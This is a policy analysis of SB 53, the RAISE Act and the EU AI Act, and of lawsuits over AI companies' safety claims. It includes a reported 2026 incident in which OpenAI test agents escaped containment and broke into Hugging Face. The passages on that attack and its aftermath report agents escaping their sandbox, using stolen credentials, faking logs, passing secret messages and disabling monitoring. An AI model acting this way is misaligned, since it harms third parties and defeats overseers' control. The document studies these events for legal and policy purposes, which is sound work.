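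California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding. The EU AI Act instead places duties on developers directly, and a company's framework is mainly a way to show that it meets them.

### Who has to follow SB 53

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

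The act requires a framework only from "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer with better training methods could build an equally capable model using less than the threshold amount. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

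### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. Another of the ten is how the company secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement sets no minimum level of security, so a company that honestly described weak security and maintained it would comply.

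When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including the results and how much outsiders took part. The assessments cover "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

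Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would help attackers. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction hid a broken commitment.

SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework without anyone's approval. The company must review the framework once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders may therefore spend up to 30 days judging the company by a version it has already replaced, and the act does not specify which version binds the company during that time.

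### Incidents and penalties under SB 53

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
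- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The injury condition leaves a large gap in the reporting of weight theft. If a foreign state copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under the first heading unless somebody was hurt. The act's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which includes thefts that damage property.

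Only the state attorney general can sue under the act. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or making a materially false statement about its compliance. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. The act has no such exemption for breaking the framework, so a developer that honestly misreads its own policy could still be in violation.

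For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The frontier companies earn far more, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, because the company might have to hand over internal documents.

To enforce the law, the attorney general also has to find out about a breach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

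### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought the act closer to California's law but kept some marked differences. For example, developers have to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law.

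Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law defines large developers by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by computing power. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Unlike California, New York will have an office set up to oversee frontier developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, so it could in principle require more detail from companies whose frameworks are vague. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will enforce some of the act's provisions and the state attorney general will enforce others.

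Private citizens cannot sue under New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists failures to meet reporting obligations and false statements as grounds for the attorney general to sue. The penalty clause may therefore differ from California's on whether a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which is worth checking before relying on the act for that purpose.

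### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the European rules but not SB 53, whatever its developer earns. CSIS warned that seemingly small differences over definitions and scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

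The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still subject to the act.

The code is more specific about weight security than SB 53. Each signer has to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, and these must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The code then lists measures for reaching the goal:

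- a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights
- encryption of the weights, and controls on physical access to the machines
- limits on the software and people that can reach the weights
- background checks on staff, and barriers to stop a model from copying itself out
- outside security reviews and staged attacks

A signer may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives. It can also leave out these protections for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The minimum names attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3, but the code does not require a signer to prove that it could stop them.

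Companies writing their own framework can start from a sample that METR (2025) published. It is based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter and includes example wording and placeholders that anyone may reuse.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

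Under the EU act, a company's breach of its own framework would be evidence that it had failed to manage its risks, not a separate violation. The company could respond that it had managed them adequately in some other way. It could not use that defense under SB 53, which makes breaking the framework itself a violation.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
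| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Yes | Check the statute; reported grounds are reporting failures and false statements | Only if it breaches a duty in the act |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
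| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which promises the law reaches

A company can have several safety policies, and SB 53 binds it to the one it publishes as its framework under the act. In May 2026, OpenAI chose its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. The same document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code.

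The choice affects OpenAI's most important promise, which is to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level. That promise appears only in the older Preparedness Framework. In the binding legal document, OpenAI promises only that it will not *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Anyone trying to enforce the promise to halt would have to persuade a court that the Preparedness Framework is part of the binding document. OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices, which helps that argument but may not be enough.

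Anthropic, too, keeps its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 still limits what either company can say in its voluntary policy, because the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a company that openly announces it is dropping a promise does not break this rule, because it has not misled anyone.

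### The Midas Project's allegation about Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, most recently with the release of GPT-6 Astra. As Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the complaint is that OpenAI failed to publish a risk assessment it had committed to. None of its major releases since May, including a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and Astra, had a published "risk tier" from the Frontier Governance Framework.

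The allegation depends on a few passages in the framework. OpenAI names four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It says it uses tiers to estimate these risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Under "Model reporting", it commits to documenting the results and publishing "details of these assessments" when a model launches.

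OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the legal framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The allegation is much stronger for some categories than for others.

| Category | OpenAI's framework | What OpenAI published on Astra | Strength of the allegation |
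|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tier 3 closely matches "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework | A finding that Astra is "Critical" | Weak, since readers can work out the tier |
| Weapons | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match "High" and "Critical" for biological and chemical weapons | An assessment under the Preparedness Framework | Weak, for the same reason |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release | No matching section | Weak, since there is no tier to assign |
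| Loss of control | Three defined tiers | Tests of alignment and monitoring, but no tier | Strong |

On loss of control, OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The missing tier also matters in substance, because OpenAI's test results bear on Tier 2. That tier describes a model that matches a human expert on complex work and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade those monitors when testers told them to. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These results alone do not put Astra in Tier 2, but an assessment of loss of control would have to weigh them.

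OpenAI has reasonable defences. It promised to publish details, but not specifically tiers, and it called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives it further discretion. So The Midas Project probably overstates its case if it means that every release needed four published tiers. Its objection that readers cannot find the result of a loss-of-control assessment is stronger, because SB 53 requires a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the framework. If OpenAI regards its alignment tests as that assessment, it could answer most of the complaint by saying so and stating its conclusion.

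The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. Three releases without a loss-of-control assessment might count as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. If each of the four categories counted separately, the maximum would be $12 million.

By early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced no inquiry into the missing assessments. He was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on the company in late September. The California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says the state is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. That monitoring could include the Midas Project's complaint, but the announcement does not show that anyone has taken the complaint up.

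### Earlier allegations against OpenAI

In February, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project had made a similar accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyberattack capability. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against its own misbehavior, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

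OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report for the same model. It also admitted having no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

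Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

SB 53 let OpenAI amend its framework if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI instead interpreted the rule in a model's safety report, resolving an ambiguity in its own favour when a release depended on the answer. Whether this also broke the law depends on the rule's original wording, and no court has ruled on that question. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

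A third accusation followed the Hugging Face attack in July. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack, at which OpenAI had promised to put safeguards in place before continuing development. The attack does look like strong evidence of that ability. But by July OpenAI had made the Frontier Governance Framework its legal document, so the promise behind this accusation is the hardest to enforce.

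### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the July attack voluntarily. At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office later said the act was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

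Three of the four definitions clearly did not fit. The ones covering model weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody reported any. The third requires a catastrophe, and the damage was far too small to count as one.

It is less clear whether the fourth definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer, applies. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The act makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but the agents were being tested for hacking ability, so the exception may not apply. The state would still have to decide that the behaviour showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". METR and Redwood published their report in late August, after Snow testified, so his answer should not be taken as a ruling on that evidence.

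The act's duty to publish a safety report did not apply either, because it begins when a company makes a model available to others, and OpenAI was still testing these models internally.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside both the act's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules. The enforcement claim is less certain, because a company's duty to follow its own framework is separate from its duty to report incidents, and OpenAI's framework covers some internal risks and describes running models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. On its opening page, Bonta's lawsuit over the attack, filed in November, relies on unfair competition and nuisance laws.

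In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Developers would have to watch for model behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session was nearly over, and Politico doubted there was enough time to pass the changes.

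Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford the extra staff and monitoring, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This would be a serious problem if the new duties applied to start-ups, but California could limit them to companies above the $500 million threshold, as it did with frameworks.

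### Do these laws reward vague frameworks?

A law that fines a company only for breaking promises it wrote itself gives the company's lawyers a reason to write fewer and weaker promises. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will try to steal a dummy model every three months, and another promises "regular security assessments". If the first runs three tests in a year and the second runs one, only the first has broken the law, even though it tested its security more often.

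The qualifier "where appropriate and practicable" in OpenAI's framework considerably weakens the Midas Project's case. Johnston said the act requires companies, at a minimum, to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and follow it. Gallagher complains more broadly that companies are writing the standards by which others judge them, and that those standards are largely inadequate.

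SB 53 limits vagueness in some ways. A framework has to describe the company's approach to all ten subjects, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. A company that wrote only that its security was "appropriate" would risk a lawsuit for failing to describe its approach. A company that deletes a precise promise must also publish its reason. And because the fines are so low, a company that values its reputation for safety may decide that a precise promise is worth the legal risk.

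The fullest defence of the approach comes from Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while the science is still uncertain. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies claim. On this view, how detailed a framework must be is one of the choices California makes as it puts the law into practice. The report also urges the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. (One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services.)

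SB 53 is useful even when a company's framework is vague, because investigators can still compare the framework with the company's records. The law does less to discourage companies from writing vague frameworks, since it does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to reject one for being too general. It also does not require companies to hire auditors. State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Without a similar requirement, California can verify companies' claims mainly through investigations.

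Attorney General Bonta could reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks without a new law, because the size of a penalty already depends on the severity of the violation. He could announce that the state will seek only small penalties when a company promptly reports that it missed a specific promise, and will challenge frameworks too vague to test. A company would then risk less by making precise commitments and reporting a minor lapse than by making empty ones. A legislature could go further and require every framework to name the attackers its security should stop, as the EU code does.

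### Federal moves to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override those laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's laws. An executive order can lead to lawsuits, but it does not itself repeal a state statute.

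Congress can override state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

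As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general AI law, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January. Democrats won the November midterm elections, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to continue but thinks the election result could lead to a federal standard.

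A federal override of state law would leave companies' frameworks in place but remove the state's power to punish a company for breaking its own. The promises would become voluntary again in the United States unless Congress imposed a similar duty. California already allows for a narrower replacement, in which its Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

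## Suing over safety claims that were not kept

A company can face a lawsuit over a safety promise even if no AI law makes the promise binding. Laws against deception cover what almost any business tells the public about its products and practices. The person suing argues that the company misled people by making the promise, rather than asking a court to enforce it.

Twitter's voluntary claim about its security led to legal duties and a financial penalty. The company told users that it protected their private information. After hackers took control of its systems twice in 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Twitter's security had been too weak for that claim to be true. Twitter settled in 2010 and accepted an order that barred it from misleading users about security for 20 years and required regular outside assessments for ten. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million for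 allegedly breaking the order.

### What a deception claim has to show

The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

- The company made a claim, either in words or by leaving something out.
- The claim was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably.
- The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

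The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it gives, so an exception in a footnote may not correct a misleading headline. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" has a broader meaning here than in an ordinary fraud case, because the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. Private plaintiffs have had to show more since 2004, when California's voters tightened the rules for them.

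| | FTC | California attorney general | Private plaintiff in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the statement | Likely to mislead reasonable customers | Likely to deceive the public | Likely to deceive the public |
| Importance to those who heard it | Likely to affect their choices | No proof that anyone relied on it | The plaintiff relied on it |
| Financial loss | Not required | Not required | The plaintiff lost money or property |
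| Main remedies | An order, with penalties for breaking it | A court order, repayment and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | A court order and repayment |

When someone sues over a safety promise, the hardest part is often proving that the promise mattered to customers. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer tests unreleased models. A bank that asked several suppliers about their security before choosing one would have a much better case.

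A promise also can't mislead people who never hear about it. The White House commitments of 2023 were public, and companies advertised that they had signed them. But the government review framework of August 2026 is private, so customers could hardly claim that its contents misled them. This secrecy therefore protects companies from this kind of lawsuit as well as from criticism.

### False statements and unkept plans

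A statement about what a company does now is true or false when the company makes it, but a plan can fail for reasons nobody foresaw. Courts therefore generally treat an unkept plan as deceptive only if the company never meant to carry it out or had no reasonable basis for thinking it could.

Suppose a company announces on 1 March that it monitors every training run, and that an outside team will test the monitoring by 1 September. In October, an investigator finds that a third of the runs in March were unmonitored and that the outside test never happened. The claim about monitoring was false from the start, even if the person who wrote it believed it. The failure to test is only a missed deadline, unless the investigator finds something like a February email cancelling the test's budget. But if the promise is still on the company's website in October, readers may reasonably assume that the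 test took place, so leaving it there could itself be misleading.

| Type of claim | Example | What would suggest deception |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Nobody can reach the weights without a colleague's approval | Records of access without approval |
| Plan | We will not release a model that fails this test | Evidence that the company had already decided to release such a model |
| Judgement | Our safeguards reduce the risk enough | Evidence that the company did not believe this or had no basis for it |
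| Vague praise | Our security is robust | Usually nothing, unless the context gives the word a definite meaning |

Most if-then commitments are plans, so they are harder to challenge as deceptive than descriptions of existing security. Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pledge to pause is even harder to challenge, but its public statements in the years before the withdrawal may be easier to challenge. If they made the pledge sound unconditional, the exception in Anthropic's policy would not necessarily protect the company, though whoever brought the case would still have to show that the difference mattered to customers.

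### The attack on Hugging Face

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an important test of these ideas for frontier AI. The suit concerns a July 2026 attack in which AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were running on experimental models whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. It said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

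Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The state counted about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

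The state also lists other incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). In one incident, agents gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

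### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

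Some of the underlying facts are not in dispute.

| Subject | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment | Its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks earlier, that agents had escaped | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
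| Monitoring | OpenAI claimed constant oversight that it did not provide | It had not been monitoring the model, because it underestimated what the model could do |
| Number of incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents | According to the state, OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to investigators |
| Public statements | They misled customers and the public | No admission |
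| The state's investigation | OpenAI obstructed it | No admission; the company says it has engaged constructively |

The claim about monitoring looks stronger than the one about containment. If OpenAI told the public that it constantly oversaw these tests, its own account of the attack contradicts that. An escape from a test environment is weaker evidence of deception, because a real control can fail. In 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote that its research systems blocked outgoing traffic by default. That could have been true even though agents later found a way around the block, but not if staff had routinely left it switched off.

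The exact wording of OpenAI's assurances will matter a great deal. "Constant oversight" is the state's description, and a court will look at what OpenAI published. A statement like "we monitor all tests" would help the state much more than "we are committed to appropriate monitoring".

Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, one of the policies at issue. Breaking a voluntary policy is evidence that the company's public description of its practices was untrue, though it is not deception by itself. The allegation is also useful to the state because OpenAI chose a different document as its binding framework under SB 53, and a statement can mislead people even if it is not in the binding document.

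The difference between 80 incidents and 27 is harder to assess. OpenAI might have counted brief, harmless escapes when it answered investigators but left them out of a public list of serious cases. If it implied that the public list was complete, though, the omissions could be deceptive too.

### Claims that do not depend on a promise

Most of the people harmed by the attack were not those whom OpenAI's safety claims might have misled. Hugging Face's customers lost control of their data because agents broke in, not because they had believed those claims. The state's other legal claims address this problem. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) describes them in a summary of the whole complaint on the forum LessWrong.

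The state argues that developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk is an unfair practice, whatever the company said about it. It also calls the agents' behaviour fraudulent, since they allegedly impersonated others and used stolen or falsified credentials. OpenAI could respond that it never told the agents to deceive anyone. The court may then have to decide when a company is responsible for a deception its AI system devised.

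The remaining claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine for conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. The state argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device. The state does not have to identify a false statement for this claim.

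Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and water. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. The California ruling helps Bonta, but the paint was already in people's homes, while much of the danger from OpenAI's tests is from attacks that have not happened. OpenAI could argue that it has fixed the problem, but the state can point to the other incidents and to a later OpenAI report describing internal agents that suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

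### What the state wants

The state is asking the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices
- order it to "abate" the nuisance, meaning to remove the danger
- make it repay money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the violations
- fine each of the two defendants $2,500 for each violation

The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if it counted 80 incidents, and $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. Courts can also count misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Many small fines could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

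The court orders the state wants could matter more than the money. Vinyas found the state's request for them "somewhat underspecified" compared with those in other states' lawsuits, which range from disclosing incidents to halting new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. An order that only told OpenAI to test safely would be as vague as many voluntary commitments. A useful order would have to specify which tests need monitoring, how quickly someone must respond to an alert and who checks compliance.

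Another weakness is that AI companies can replace their leading models several times before an ordinary lawsuit reaches trial. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

### The subpoena and OpenAI's response

Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The state alleges that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the lawsuit helps the state even before any ruling, because the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath through the court.

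According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading labs have found. Pusateri added that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents.

The evaluator METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). This could help OpenAI argue that its testing was reasonable by industry standards. It is a poor answer to the deception claim, because a company that knows nobody can reliably control these models has more reason not to assure the public that it can. The improvements since July do not make earlier statements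 true, though they may affect what the court orders.

### Why use general law?

Bonta publicly justified the suit by saying that new technology does not put anyone above existing law. "Whether it's a car or a toy," he said, companies should not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

The older laws also have practical advantages, because the state can use them to challenge the testing itself as well as what OpenAI said about it. SB 53 has no general rule against unsafe testing, and a state official had already testified that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported under it. However, the older laws are less certain, because a company can't look up how much monitoring is enough to avoid creating a public nuisance the way it can look up which documents SB 53 requires it to publish.

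Other plaintiffs have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, and the state's Attorney General also called the company's conduct a public nuisance. Eight more states sued in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Vinyas notes that most of these cases focus on ChatGPT's users, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the wider public as the victims. A customer's complaint about a chatbot's advice fits more easily into consumer law, but it provides little evidence about whether the company tested its unreleased models safely.

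In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings. For example, it cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must show that they themselves lost money or property. The state's highest court made this easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can count resources it diverted from its normal work to respond to an unfair practice.

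### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

If a company can be sued for describing its security but not for staying silent, its lawyers will recommend silence. The problem is worse under deception law than under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework. Lawsuits can also penalise companies for being candid about danger. California used OpenAI's own report, which described agents that disabled monitoring, against the company, and the nonprofits used warnings that safety advocates had wanted companies to give.

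In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could be subject to false advertising laws. Nike responded by not publishing its corporate responsibility report for that year. It settled the case in 2003, and by 2005 it was publishing such reports again, along with a list of its suppliers' factories. The person who sued Nike had not claimed any financial loss, so he could not have brought the case under the rules in force since 2004. Companies now have less to fear from private critics, though state officials can still sue.

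The best reply to the worry is that a company can avoid liability for deception by making its statements accurate, either by improving its practice to match the claim or by narrowing the claim. If it is true, "Between March and June we monitored 70% of our test runs" is legally safer than "we robustly monitor our models" and more useful to anyone judging the company. The public would lose some sweeping assurances, but nobody could have relied on them.

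A company that says nothing about safety can still be sued. California could have brought its unfair-practices and public-nuisance claims even if OpenAI had published nothing about monitoring. If a court accepts those claims, companies will have a reason to test more safely whether or not they promise to. If it accepts only the deception claim, companies will have a stronger incentive to say less, because their legal risk will come mainly from what they publish.

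The reply works less well for plans than for facts. A company can check whether it monitors its tests today, but it cannot be sure that it will be able to pause a future model. The law allows for honest plans that fail, but that may not reassure a cautious lawyer. Companies could reduce this risk by stating what a plan depends on and promptly announcing any changes to it.

When courts set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, they must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, so a company that quickly corrects its own false statement should pay less than one that knowingly leaves it in place.
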